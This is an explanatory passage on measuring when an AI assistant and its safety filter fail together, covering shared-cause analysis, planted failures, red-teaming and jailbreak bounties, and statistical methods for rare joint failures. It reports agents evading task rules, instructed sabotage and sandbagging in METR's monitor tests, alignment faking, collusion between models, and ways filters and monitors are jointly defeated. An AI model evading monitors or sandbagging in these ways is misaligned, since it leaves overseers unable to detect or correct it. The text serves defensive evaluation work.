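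Nuclear engineers look for common causes of failure by asking what two components share. The US guide NUREG/CR-5485 separates the *root cause*, the condition that makes a component fail, from the *coupling factor*, which lets that condition affect several components. If a flood disables two pumps in the same basement, the flood is the root cause and the shared location is the coupling factor. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) lists the guide's other examples of coupling factors, which include design, installation and maintenance.

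Engineers can often remove a coupling factor when they can't remove the cause. For example, they can't prevent every flood, but they can put the pumps on different floors. A *cause–defence matrix* lists possible causes as rows and defences as columns, and each cell shows whether the defence works against the cause. Engineers can expect joint failures from any cause whose row has no effective defence.

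Shorthill and colleagues explain that a joint software failure needs a shared defect and a shared trigger. Two controllers running the same code have the same defects, but they fail together only if both receive an input that triggers one. The researchers therefore replaced physical separation with similarity of inputs when they adapted a hardware scoring scheme to software. An assistant and its filter usually process the same conversation, so they share most triggers. The evaluator should therefore concentrate on shared defects, such as those from common training data, a common labelling guide or a common underlying model.

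The list should also include shared assumptions, like the false one about horizontal velocity that destroyed the first Ariane 5. If a model and its monitor both assume, for example, that their environment is isolated, some tests should make that assumption false.

The resulting list of conditions that might weaken both parts depends heavily on judgement, so it is more useful for choosing tests than for predicting a failure rate. Staff at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, warn that uncertainty in this kind of analysis can exaggerate the danger of common causes. Turning the list into a number can also understate it. Shorthill and colleagues describe a method that estimates the beta factor by multiplying scores for 19 defences, where 1 means no protection. If 18 defences score 0.99 and one scores 0.1, the product is 0.083, which looks reassuring even though 18 of the defences give almost no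 protection.

### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied similar reasoning to AI safety techniques. They compared seven techniques with seven *failure modes*, which are conditions in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods had almost the same weaknesses. They were training on human ratings, training on another AI model's ratings, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to five conditions:

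- AI abilities become very high or jump suddenly.
- The model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes misbehaviour in many other areas.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- The model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way.

The second and third techniques are also vulnerable to collusion between AI models, so combining all three would add little protection in any of the five conditions.

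Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which changes a model's internal states. Debate could expose a deceptive model, while representation engineering doesn't depend on answers being easy to judge. But in their table, they mark both as vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, along with every other technique except Scientist AI, a proposal for a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Tests that resemble the training data are poorly suited to revealing dangerous generalisation.

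Dung and Mai's analysis is conceptual. They ran no experiments, call their work exploratory, and give verdicts instead of probabilities. Some verdicts are debatable even on their own account. For iterated amplification, in which a human breaks hard tasks into parts for weaker AI models, they write that deception and collusion may occur, but they mark neither as a weakness in their table. Two techniques with the same failure mode might also fail on different inputs, so the table is useful for choosing what to test, but not for estimating how often the techniques fail together.

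### Testing combinations of conditions

An evaluator can turn a list of conditions into tests by dividing inputs into *strata*, groups defined by properties such as language, length, date, subject or the tool an agent uses. *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) describes testing a road-sign classifier on images with simulated haze and blur at a range of strengths. Five strengths of each would give 25 combinations, and applying every combination to the same 100 images would give 25 test sets. The classifier's accuracy on each set shows which combinations make its performance unsafe. An evaluator could do the same with text by placing one request in conversations of increasing length and in several languages.

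Two strata are easy to overlook. One is the form in which a case arrives, such as a prompt, a response or a record of an agent's actions. *UniGuard* found that a trained guard model did not naturally group different versions of the same unsafe case. Even after further safety training by ordinary methods, the example closest to a case in the model's internal representation was another version of that case only 18% of the time. The guard might still flag every version, but testing only one doesn't establish that.

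The other is time. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating AI agents and related systems. Only 14 were mainly about whether evidence of good behaviour remains valid as memory, software and working conditions change. Another reason to test by date is that both parts may be unaware of events that happened after they were trained.

Combinations matter because one condition may weaken the system while another weakens the safeguard. Suppose that an assistant had little safety training in Swahili, and that its filter learned only from short messages. Neither condition weakens both parts, so a row-by-row reading of the cause–defence matrix finds no shared weakness. A long conversation in Swahili weakens both. Here is how an evaluator might divide 1,000 tests, using failure rates from a small pilot study:

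| Conversation | Share of use | Assistant fails | Filter misses | Both fail | Tests, by share of use | Tests, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, English | 90% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.001% | 900 | 100 |
| Long, English | 7% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03% | 70 | 100 |
| Short, Swahili | 2.5% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 25 | 100 |
| Long, Swahili | 0.5% | 10% | 30% | 3% | 5 | 700 |

Long Swahili conversations make up 0.5% of use but account for 73% of the expected joint failures. Allocating tests in proportion to use would produce 0.2 joint failures on average, and about four in five such test sets would contain none. The targeted tests would produce about 21. A later section explains how to convert that count into a failure rate in use.

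The other three cells still get 100 tests each because the pilot rates may be wrong. In these cells the evaluator should also test each part separately, giving the filter a bad answer even when the assistant behaves well. If the filter then misses ten bad answers to short Swahili requests when only one miss was expected, the evaluator can move more of the budget to that cell without waiting for a joint failure. The "both fail" column assumes that the two parts fail independently within each cell, so its values are good enough for ranking the cells but probably too low.

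The number of combinations grows quickly. Four conditions with three settings each give 81, but nine well-chosen combinations include every pair of settings at least once. Testing those nine would reveal a weakness that appears only with a particular language and length, but could miss one that also requires a particular tool.

### Holding out whole sources

Unlike stratified testing, testing on a source that neither part has learned from doesn't require the evaluator to name the conditions that matter. The evaluator lists every dataset, period and topic used to train either part, then tests the two parts together on material outside the combined list.

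Separate random splits don't produce test cases in which both parts are likely to fail. If two teams each hold out a random quarter of the same collection, only a sixteenth of it is new to both the assistant and the filter. On the rest of the filter's test set, the assistant may do well because it has already seen the examples, which hides joint failures. Even that sixteenth comes from the same sources as the training data, so the teams need to agree in advance on whole sources that neither will use.

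Fomin's experiments show why it helps to check whether sources overlap and whether each contains both malicious and harmless prompts. Two of the 18 datasets contained attacks on the same password-protection prompts, so Fomin treated them as one. Of the resulting 17, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones. A test on a source with only one kind of prompt can measure misses or false alarms, but not both.

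The drop also varied greatly between sources. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points across the six datasets with official test sets. Each held-out source is only one example of new data, so the result on one is weak evidence about the next, however many prompts it contains.

Outsiders often can't tell what a large model was trained on. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, every guard model was less accurate on newly written prompts than on public ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B's accuracy fell from 65% to 24%. One possible reason is that the public prompts were in the training data. Evaluators are therefore safer using material that is newly written or that dates from after both parts were trained. Once developers use that material to fix the failures it reveals, it is no longer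 new, so evaluators have a reason to keep some of it private.

### Planting failures

All these methods still need the system to fail, and a good system seldom does. Engineers avoid the wait with *fault injection*, which means causing failures on purpose to see whether the safeguard stops them. Applied to a filter, it means placing known bad answers in conversations. (*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) uses the term for introducing faults into a language model's own computation, which tests the model instead of its filter.)

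Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, describe such a test by four sets. For a chat filter they would be:

- **Faults:** the bad answers to plant.
- **Activation:** the conversations in which to plant them.
- **Readouts:** what the evaluator records, such as the filter's verdict and whether the answer reached the user.
- **Measures:** what the evaluator calculates from the records, above all the filter's coverage of the planted failures.

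A planted fault tests a safeguard's handling of errors only if it causes an error, so a planted answer that turns out to be harmless in its conversation does not test a filter. The safeguard must also act in time. Arlat and colleagues define coverage as a function of time, so a monitor that flags an agent's command only after it has run would have no coverage at the time of execution. An error can disappear without being detected, perhaps because some other mechanism removed it. The evaluator therefore needs to record which part stopped each failure, or a failure stopped by a timeout may be counted as one the filter caught.

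Evaluators already use planted failures to test monitors of AI agents. METR (2025) built a collection of 10,919 agent runs called MALT, which includes 103 natural examples of agents trying to get around a task's rules. METR found no natural examples of deliberate sabotage or underperformance, so it instructed models to behave this way and collected 1,505 such runs. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs while incorrectly flagging 5% of the harmless ones.

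Models often mentioned in their reasoning that the user had told them to sabotage the task, so a monitor could have detected the instruction instead of the sabotage. The researchers had another model remove these mentions, and they put the reasoning from every run through the same editing so that the editing would not be a clue. But METR warns that the planted behaviour is often obvious and that agents might be capable of subtler strategies.

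### When planted failures are too easy

Planted failures distort measured coverage more when their mix of blatant and subtle failures differs more from the assistant's own. The filter described earlier stops 95% of blatant failures and 20% of subtle ones. If 90% of the planted failures are blatant, its measured coverage is 87.5%. If only 30% of the assistant's own failures are blatant, its true coverage is 42.5%. Planting more failures in the same proportions makes the measured figure more precise but no closer to the true one.

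To reduce this bias, Arlat and colleagues recommend choosing both the faults and the inputs that activate them at random from those expected in use. That is difficult for an AI model, because nobody has a complete list of its failures. If the evaluator knows roughly how common each kind of failure is, weighting the results by those shares corrects for kinds that are over- or underrepresented in the test. Weighting doesn't help if planted subtle failures are easier to catch than natural subtle ones.

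Failures written by a language model are more varied but not necessarily more realistic. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared rules with language models as ways to plant faults in cloud software. The language models could make changes that no rule covered, but sometimes replaced too much of the original program. A fault that stops a service from starting tests something different from a small one that leaves it running with inconsistent data. The study recommends controlling the size of each change. It also treats the faults a language model produces as learned from its training data. If the filter was trained on similar data, it may already recognise the planted failures.

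### Replaying the system's own failures

The best way to check planted failures is to test the safeguard on failures that the system actually produced, each in its original conversation. Even 20 can be enough to expose a bad library of planted failures. If coverage were really 87.5%, as the planted failures indicated, the filter would miss two or three of the 20. If coverage were 42.5%, it would miss eleven or twelve, which would almost never happen by chance if the 87.5% figure were right.

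If the recorded failures come mainly from the filter's own alarms, its coverage will look too high, so they need another source, such as complaints, audits or users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one case, the assistant had written a spreadsheet program that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to delete only some cells, and the mistake became clear only when the user complained.

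This source has its own bias, because a user who wanted harmful help has no reason to be upset at getting it. In one conversation, the assistant polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The models flagged the conversation only because the message itself expressed distress, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch.

Recorded failures also become outdated when developers retrain the system. Evaluators can keep the recorded conversations and have the new version write the replies, as OpenAI did when forecasting misbehaviour before release. The new replies will contain current failures, but evaluators have to find them again. Automated selection can reduce this work. For example, OpenAI has described LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the most useful conversations for safety evaluation.

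### Causes that nobody listed

The main objection to choosing cases this way is that it tests only the causes someone has anticipated. If the same people build the assistant, train the filter and list the strata, they may overlook the same condition all three times. Vardal and colleagues, for example, trained their monitor on the same kinds of degraded image that had revealed the classifier's weaknesses. If their list of degradations omits a condition that matters, neither the monitor's training nor a test set made from that list will include it. They suggest testing the monitor on outside datasets as well.

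Their procedure also partly addresses the objection, because it simulates effects instead of causes. Rain, fog and dust can all blur an image or change its colours, so a test with blurred images covers some causes of blur that nobody thought of. Similarly, an evaluator can delete the middle of a conversation without listing every software fault that might delete it.

Held-out sources and users' reactions also help, since neither requires the evaluator to name a cause first. But a new source contains only the surprises its authors included, and users' reactions arrive after release, when the failure may already have done harm. An evaluator can also reserve part of the budget for random samples of real use. These will seldom contain a rare joint failure, but the mistakes each part makes separately may reveal a weakness to add to the list. Red teaming, in which people or programs search for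 failures without keeping to a list, can find some of the failures these methods miss.

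## Red teaming the system and its safeguards together

In *red teaming*, people or programs act as attackers and search for ways to make an AI system do harm. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, define a red team as people with a financial or other incentive to show a developer, safely, that they can get past its safeguards. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a study of 100 AI products which concluded that red teaming differs fundamentally from benchmarking. A benchmark gives every model the same fixed cases, whereas a red team chooses each attempt after seeing how the last one went, so it follows up partial successes and drops approaches that fail. If it attacks a system and its safeguards together, its search moves towards inputs that defeat every part at once,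 however rare those inputs are in ordinary use.

### When attackers choose the inputs

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) applied the theory of difficulty functions to computer security. They considered two programs that watch a network for intrusions, each with its own probability of missing any given attack. As with programs that fail by accident, the share of attacks that both miss is an average over the attacks that occur. But in security the mix of attacks is "under the control of attackers", who can change it when they learn what works.

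In this hypothetical example, an assistant and its filter face three types of attack. The fifth column is correct only if the two parts fail independently within each type. The last column doesn't depend on this, because the two parts can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails.

| Attack | Share of attacks now | Assistant fails | Filter misses | Both fail | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
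| Type 1 | 90% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Type 2 | 9.9% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Type 3 | 0.1% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 50% |

With the present mix of attacks, multiplying the two parts' overall failure rates gives an expected joint failure rate of 0.18%. The actual rate is 0.13%, so the error correlation φ is slightly negative. But attackers who discover type 3 can stop using the other types, and then 30% of attacks succeed, about 230 times the present rate. The average correlation doesn't reveal this risk because type 3 is too rare in the present mix to affect it much.

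Attackers can also reuse an input that works. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders may exploit a newly discovered vulnerability intensively until someone fixes it, so they treat the first use of a new attack separately from the intrusions that follow. A joint failure that would occur once in a million inputs in random testing could happen many times a day after someone publishes the input that causes it.

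### Why separate results don't add up

A second layer of defence may multiply an attacker's work or add almost nothing to it. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system, any one of which could keep the service running. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort, but if all 13 have the same defect, attacking the extra servers takes very little additional effort.

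The same applies to an assistant and its filter. Suppose a tester needs five hours to find an input that defeats the assistant when the filter is off, and five hours to find one that the filter misses. Defeating both together may not take the ten hours these add up to. It may take only five if one weakness affects both parts, and the tester may never succeed if every change that gets an input past the filter also spoils the assistant's answer. Provided that neither part alters what the other receives, defeating both should take at least as long as defeating the harder one, because an input that defeats the pair also defeats each part alone.

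Alotaibi and Ahmed's predictions from separate searches erred in both directions, too low in one version of their study and too high in another.

Still, testing everything at once is often impractical, as *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), acknowledges. It recommends the method that Clymer and colleagues describe, in which a red team attacks the assistant's refusal training and its input and output filters together. The developer tests account bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to search for attacks. Instead of banning testers during the main test, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their recorded time. The size of the penalty depends on how long a second team takes to get a new account.

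Dividing the work here seems sensible. The filters and the assistant respond to the same input, so a single weakness could defeat them all. Getting a new account is a separate task from finding an input that exploits such a weakness, so adding the times for these two tasks is easier to defend.

### Counting only joint failures

A red team searches for whatever it is rewarded for finding. If it is paid for any harmful answer from the assistant alone, it may spend its time on inputs that the filter would have caught. A *joint objective* avoids this by counting an attempt only if the system fails and the safeguards, as deployed, don't stop the failure.

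The main prize in one of OpenAI's public bounties required a prompt to get past both the model and its moderation system. According to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that would defeat GPT-5.5's protections on five biology questions without triggering moderation. OpenAI also offered smaller awards for partial successes. The offer covered only the desktop version of the coding tool Codex.

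Programs can also attack a model and its safeguards together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an automated attacker, a language model without safety training, that tries to get help with cyberattacks from the model while its filters are in place. The attacker can make up to 400 calls and learns when the filters block it. Each task has a concrete goal in a contained environment, and a program checks whether the attacker achieved it. Without that check, the test might count as a success an answer that looks dangerous but doesn't work. Clymer and colleagues handle the same problem by grading each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer of a model with no safeguards.

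The objective should also reflect what the product does after a block. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request, most interfaces send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The final answer the user receives can therefore depend on both models and the filters, so the evaluator needs to score that answer.

Evaluators also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Testers from Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards, but Anthropic concluded that its policy allowed the individual requests in all 11. A filter can thus enforce its policy correctly while a user gets closer to a forbidden goal. Scoring the completed task would at least show how far the user got, which evaluators would miss if they scored only single requests.

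Attempts that defeat only one part are worth recording, even though they don't meet a joint objective. If many inputs get past the filter and only the assistant's refusals stop them, a small change to the assistant could turn those inputs into joint failures.

### What evaluators test now

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out five steps for developers: state what their safeguards must prevent and against which attackers, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and judge whether all this is enough. The guidance recommends that outsiders gather or check the evidence. It accepts red teaming of either the combined safeguards or single components, so a developer could follow it without attacking the safeguards together.

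Other guidance gives the whole deployment more weight. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025) argues that red teams should make it a priority. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, says that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards. GovAI wants developers to report results for each major way they offer a model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1, but vetted customers get it with looser safeguards, so testing one version reveals little about joint failures in the other.

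Developers now publish tests of the model, of the safeguard, and of the two together. The table gives examples from Anthropic's card, OpenAI's account of GPT-6 Astra, SC Media's report on the earlier Claude Fable 5, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. A *universal jailbreak* is a method that works for many different harmful requests.

| What was attacked | Tester and effort | Result |
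|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra's own refusals | OpenAI, using its set of cybersecurity jailbreaks | Refused 91.5% |
| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters | Anthropic, using a fixed set of harmful examples | Top of the scale |
| Fable 5.1 with its filters | Anthropic's automated attacker, eight runs | About as robust as Fable 5 |
| Fable 5.1 with its filters | Trajectory Labs, about 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete working exploit, no universal jailbreak |
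| Fable 5 with its filters | Public bounty, about 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for a specific task |
| Two leading systems released six months apart | UK AISI's experts | Universal jailbreaks after 10 minutes and after more than 7 hours |

Neither of the first two results can reveal a joint failure. They also show that a fixed test set provides little information about a strong safeguard. Fable 5.1's filters got the highest possible score, so that test can't distinguish them from better ones, whereas a search can continue until it finds a failure or the money runs out.

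UK AISI's last comparison suggests that extra safeguards help. Its experts broke the earlier system with a publicly known method, but breaking the later one took a new method and roughly 40 times as much expert effort. Still, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In 2026 its experts found another, which defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

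Protection also varied with the type of request, and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. UK AISI warns that a capable model may even be easier to attack if it can interpret inputs that a weaker monitor can't. Upgrading the model but not the monitor could then create new joint failures.

Testers' access affects all these results. BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards in a weekly cycle, using tools the public does not have. Clymer and colleagues want red teams to have at least as much information and as many resources as the attackers they stand in for. They also warn against using testers who own shares in the developer, since finding a serious failure could delay a release and cost those testers money.

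### Training on some cases and reserving others

When a red team finds a joint failure, the developer will naturally want to add it to the training data of both the assistant and the filter. This may well make the product safer, but the two can still fail together on cases missing from that shared data, as Popov and Littlewood showed for programs that share a test suite. Because both now do well on the known cases, a later test with similar cases will produce better results than it should.

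Developers already train on discovered cases. Anthropic repeatedly added attacks from its automated red teamers to the training data for its cybersecurity filters. Clymer and colleagues allow training on a red team's inputs only through the routine patching that will also operate after release, so that the safeguards don't "overfit" to the team's strategies. In their example, patching happens every 24 hours, or sooner if a tester gets three harmful requests answered. The limit of three reflects the number of answers an attacker could use in a day. Without this limit, a tester who found one working attack could use it on the whole list of requests before the first patch.

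To keep a fair test, the developer has to reserve whole families of related cases. Suppose a red team finds 60 joint failures, five variations on each of 12 weaknesses. If the developer reserves 20 at random and trains on the other 40, each reserved case has a more than 99% chance of sharing its weakness with a training case. Reserving all the variations on four weaknesses avoids this. If the retrained stack then stops all 40 training cases but only 8 of the 20 reserved ones, the developer has patched the weaknesses it trained on without doing much about the others.

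A developer can't leave a serious vulnerability open to preserve a test. It can instead block the reserved cases in the live product with a temporary rule, keep them out of the training data, and switch the rule off when testing the next version. It can also hire a second red team whose findings go into training only after the developer has used them for a test.

Even reserved cases can make a new version look safer than it is. Suppose an input gets past the stack on half of all tries, and the red team records it after a success. On a retry against the same stack, it will fail half the time, so a collection of such inputs would show a large improvement when nothing had changed. Repeating every case several times on both versions removes that error. A second bias remains because the red team selected the cases on which the old version failed, and the new version may have different weaknesses.

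A fresh search is therefore the better comparison. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested jailbreaks found in earlier periods, which can show that they are still blocked, and ran new searches with its latest automated attackers, which can find unknown ones. When Anthropic changed the tasks for its automated attacker, it reran the attacks on four models, so those models' results are easier to compare than figures from different versions of the test. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends tracking versions because changing a model or its prompt can alter a product's behaviour even if the rest of the code stays the same.

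The cases that red teamers find can also show which part to strengthen. Littlewood and Strigini recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. In the example with three types of attack, halving the filter's miss rate on type 1 would barely hinder an attacker who knows about type 3. Cutting its miss rate on type 3 from 50% to 5% would reduce that attacker's success rate from 30% to 3%.

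### What a search can establish

A successful red team proves that a joint failure exists and shows roughly how much effort it took to find, but not how often it will happen. The public bounty for Fable 5 produced two jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts. That ratio can't be used as the success rate for malicious requests, because participants were learning from their failures and anyone who knows a working method can start with it. The ratio also doesn't apply to ordinary users, who aren't trying to defeat the safeguards.

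The effort an attack requires can also fall suddenly, because a jailbreak that took an expert seven hours to develop may take the next person a few minutes to copy. Anthropic therefore considers how easily an attacker could obtain a jailbreak when rating its severity. It also considers how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works for, and how much human effort it takes to turn into an attack.

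When a red team finds nothing, how much we can conclude depends on how hard it looked. Suppose that testers find joint failures at random, at a constant average rate of one every 25 hours. They would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 74 hours, the time that Trajectory Labs spent on Fable 5.1, while 1,000 hours of equally skilled effort would turn up about 40. Real searches don't have a constant rate, because testers run out of ideas or suddenly find a productive one, so this calculation is only a guide to how much a short search could miss.

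Estimating harm from the effort an attack takes requires further assumptions about who will attack and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues combine a red team's results with experts' estimates of both. In one simulation, all the safeguards fail at once, and the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit. The developer plans to respond within one month, so it has time to act. They describe the simulation's parameters as highly uncertain, and the plan wouldn't work for harms that need only a few requests. Littlewood and Strigini expected attacks by large crowds to be fairly predictable from past data, but thought it would be nearly impossible to forecast a single attack by a hostile government statistically.

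Red teams can also concentrate on the wrong failures. Testers trying to get help with weapons or cyberattacks have little reason to investigate an honest user's long conversation in Swahili, even if the assistant and its filter both perform poorly in such conversations. New attack methods will also appear after the test ends. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) argues that red teaming always lags behind them, and recommends monitoring the whole application in use so that developers can detect and investigate failures that testers missed.

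## Estimating and bounding the joint failure rate

An evaluator can estimate the failure rate in use from tests on hand-picked cases if they know how much more common each case is in the tests than in use, and correct for it. Without this correction, a red team's success rate is not an estimate of the failure rate in use. When there are too few data for a good estimate, an evaluator can sometimes prove an upper limit on the joint failure rate without knowing how the failures of the system and its safeguards are correlated.

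### Weighting the results of skewed tests

Statisticians call the correction *importance sampling*. Let J(x) be 1 if input x causes a joint failure and 0 if it doesn't. The joint failure rate in use is the average of J over the operating distribution Q. If the evaluator draws inputs from a different test distribution P, multiplying and dividing by P(x) gives

joint failure rate = Σ Q(x)·J(x) = Σ P(x) · [Q(x)/P(x)] · J(x)

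The right-hand side averages over the inputs that the evaluator draws, counting each joint failure as Q(x)/P(x) instead of 1. If a case is 500 times as common in the tests as in use, a failure on it counts as 1/500. The result is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as P gives a nonzero probability to every input that can cause a joint failure in use. A deliberately skewed P is called a *proposal*.

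In the earlier example with two classes of input, unusual inputs make up 0.1% of use, and the system and the safeguard each fail on half of them and on 0.1% of routine inputs. The joint failure rate is 0.00025, so 2,000 random tests would produce half a joint failure on average. Suppose that the evaluator instead spends 1,000 of the 2,000 tests on unusual inputs. Each unusual input then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each routine one has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. About 250 of the unusual inputs cause joint failures and the routine ones almost certainly cause none, so

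estimate = 250 × 0.002 / 2,000 = 0.00025

The count of 250 would typically vary by about 14 from one such test to the next, which gives a standard error of about 5%. Random testing would need about 1.3 million inputs to be as precise.

That 5% excludes the routine inputs. In the example, one routine input in a million causes a joint failure, so a set of 1,000 routine tests has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. If it did, that single failure would have a weight of 2 and raise the estimate fivefold. Accounting for this possibility raises the standard error to about 14%.

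The evaluator also doesn't know that routine joint failures are so rare. If 1,000 routine tests produce none, the 3/n rule implies only that their rate is probably below 0.3%, which is twelve times the estimated total rate. The skewed test therefore measures the known weakness well but does little to rule out other weaknesses.

Suppose 0.1% of the routine inputs belong to another hard kind that nobody has noticed, on which each part also fails half the time. The true joint failure rate is then about 0.0005. In 78% of such tests, no hidden input causes a joint failure, and the evaluator reports 0.00025 with an apparent error of 5%. In most of the remaining tests, one hidden input causes a joint failure, and the estimate jumps to about 0.00125. The estimate is correct on average over many tests, but is likely to be wrong by a factor of two or more in any single test.

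### A guaranteed limit from weighted tests

If a proposal almost never draws some kind of input, a failure on that input has an enormous weight. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, avoid this with a *defensive mixture*. They draw a share α of the tests from the region where they expect failures and the rest from ordinary use, so no weight can exceed 1/(1−α). From this cap they derive an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with probability at least 1−β:

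limit = average + √(2V·ln(2/β)/N) + 7·ln(2/β) / (3(N−1)(1−α))

The average is the importance sampling estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, and N is the number of tests. The two-class test is almost exactly a defensive mixture with α equal to one half. With 2,000 tests and 95% confidence, the upper limit is about 0.9%, which is about 35 times the estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the last term. Even 2,000 random tests with no joint failures would give a smaller upper limit, 0.15%.

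The last term shrinks in proportion to N, so the method needs many tests. Dietrich and colleagues tried it on a simulated four-rotor drone whose true failure rate was about 1.37%. After a million tests, and at a very high confidence level, their upper limit on the failure rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling. The region where they expected failures left out some of the real ones, but 85% of their tests came from ordinary use and could still detect the missed failures.

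Proof can sometimes remove the doubt about routine inputs. Ray and Thakkar's method guarantees an error bound that combines the sampling uncertainty with the share of inputs that neither sampling nor proof has resolved. In their monitoring program, one call to an automated solver proves that 99.43% of inputs are safe, so every test can go to the remaining 0.57%. On programs with rare, concentrated failures, combining proof with sampling took up to 100 times fewer runs than sampling alone. The method requires code that a solver can analyse, so it might work for a rule engine but not for a large language model, whose evaluators still have to test routine inputs.

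### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Importance sampling works well only if the evaluator can guess where the failures are. *Subset simulation*, which structural engineers have used for over two decades, instead approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare events. It needs a score for how close each input comes to causing a failure. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

1. Test a batch of ordinary inputs and keep the tenth with the highest scores.
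2. Make small random changes to those inputs, rejecting any change that takes the score below the cut-off, until there is a full new batch.
3. Keep the top tenth of the new batch, and repeat until failures are common.

Each event contains the next, so the joint failure rate is the product of the shares of inputs kept at each stage. A rate of 0.00025, for example, is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.25. Four batches of 2,000 inputs would be enough to reach this rate, and about 500 inputs in the last batch would cause joint failures. Those 500 would carry less information than 500 independent failures, because many would be variations on the same input. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of tests at about 100,000 in stages, compared with 10 million random tests for an error of 10%.

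To score joint failures, an evaluator can use the lower of the two parts' failure scores. An assistant's score might be the probability that it complies with a harmful request, and a filter's might be the probability it assigns to "safe". If the evaluator rescales both so that each part fails at the same value, the lower score reaches that value only when both parts fail. An average would be a worse guide, since an input that completely fools the filter could score well even if the assistant would always refuse it. For a stack, the evaluator would use the lowest score of all the parts.

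Within each stage, the random changes must preserve the relative frequencies that inputs have in use. Engineers have standard rules for doing this with quantities such as wind speed. It is harder with prompts, because a language model that rewrites them will favour some wordings. The stages can also miss an isolated failure, such as an odd string of characters that defeats both parts when no similar string defeats either.

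Scores can guide importance sampling too. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) analyses failures that need two rare conditions. If an input falls in the dangerous region with probability δ and then causes a failure with probability ε, random search needs about 1/(δε) attempts to find a failure. In the two-class example, that is 1/(0.001 × 0.25), or 4,000. DIFFTILT multiplies the probability of each scenario by e^(βS), where S is the scenario's failure score and β, which here is unrelated to confidence, sets how strongly high scores are favoured. This makes failures more common if they generally score higher than other scenarios.

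Khandait and colleagues use the method to find failures of simulated vehicles and other control systems, so their scenario generator doesn't have to be realistic. An evaluator who wants to estimate the failure rate in deployment would need a realistic generator, because the weights can only convert the results back to the generator's own mix of scenarios.

### A test on jailbreaks

SCARCE applies subset simulation to neural networks, for which nobody knows how to write a good failure score by hand. It scores each input by how close the network's internal representation of it is to those of known failures. Wang, Dong and colleagues first tested this on a classifier of handwritten digits, using random disturbances of 100 images. They measured the true failure rate by testing a million disturbed copies of each image, and it averaged 0.40%. A conventional version of subset simulation estimated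 the rate at 0.96%. SCARCE's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller, though it used about 50% more tests.

The researchers then estimated how often jailbreaks would succeed against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct if only a small fraction of users were attackers. Another language model played the attacker, rewriting each request over up to 20 turns. When attackers made up 0.1% to 10% of users, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true error could be much larger.

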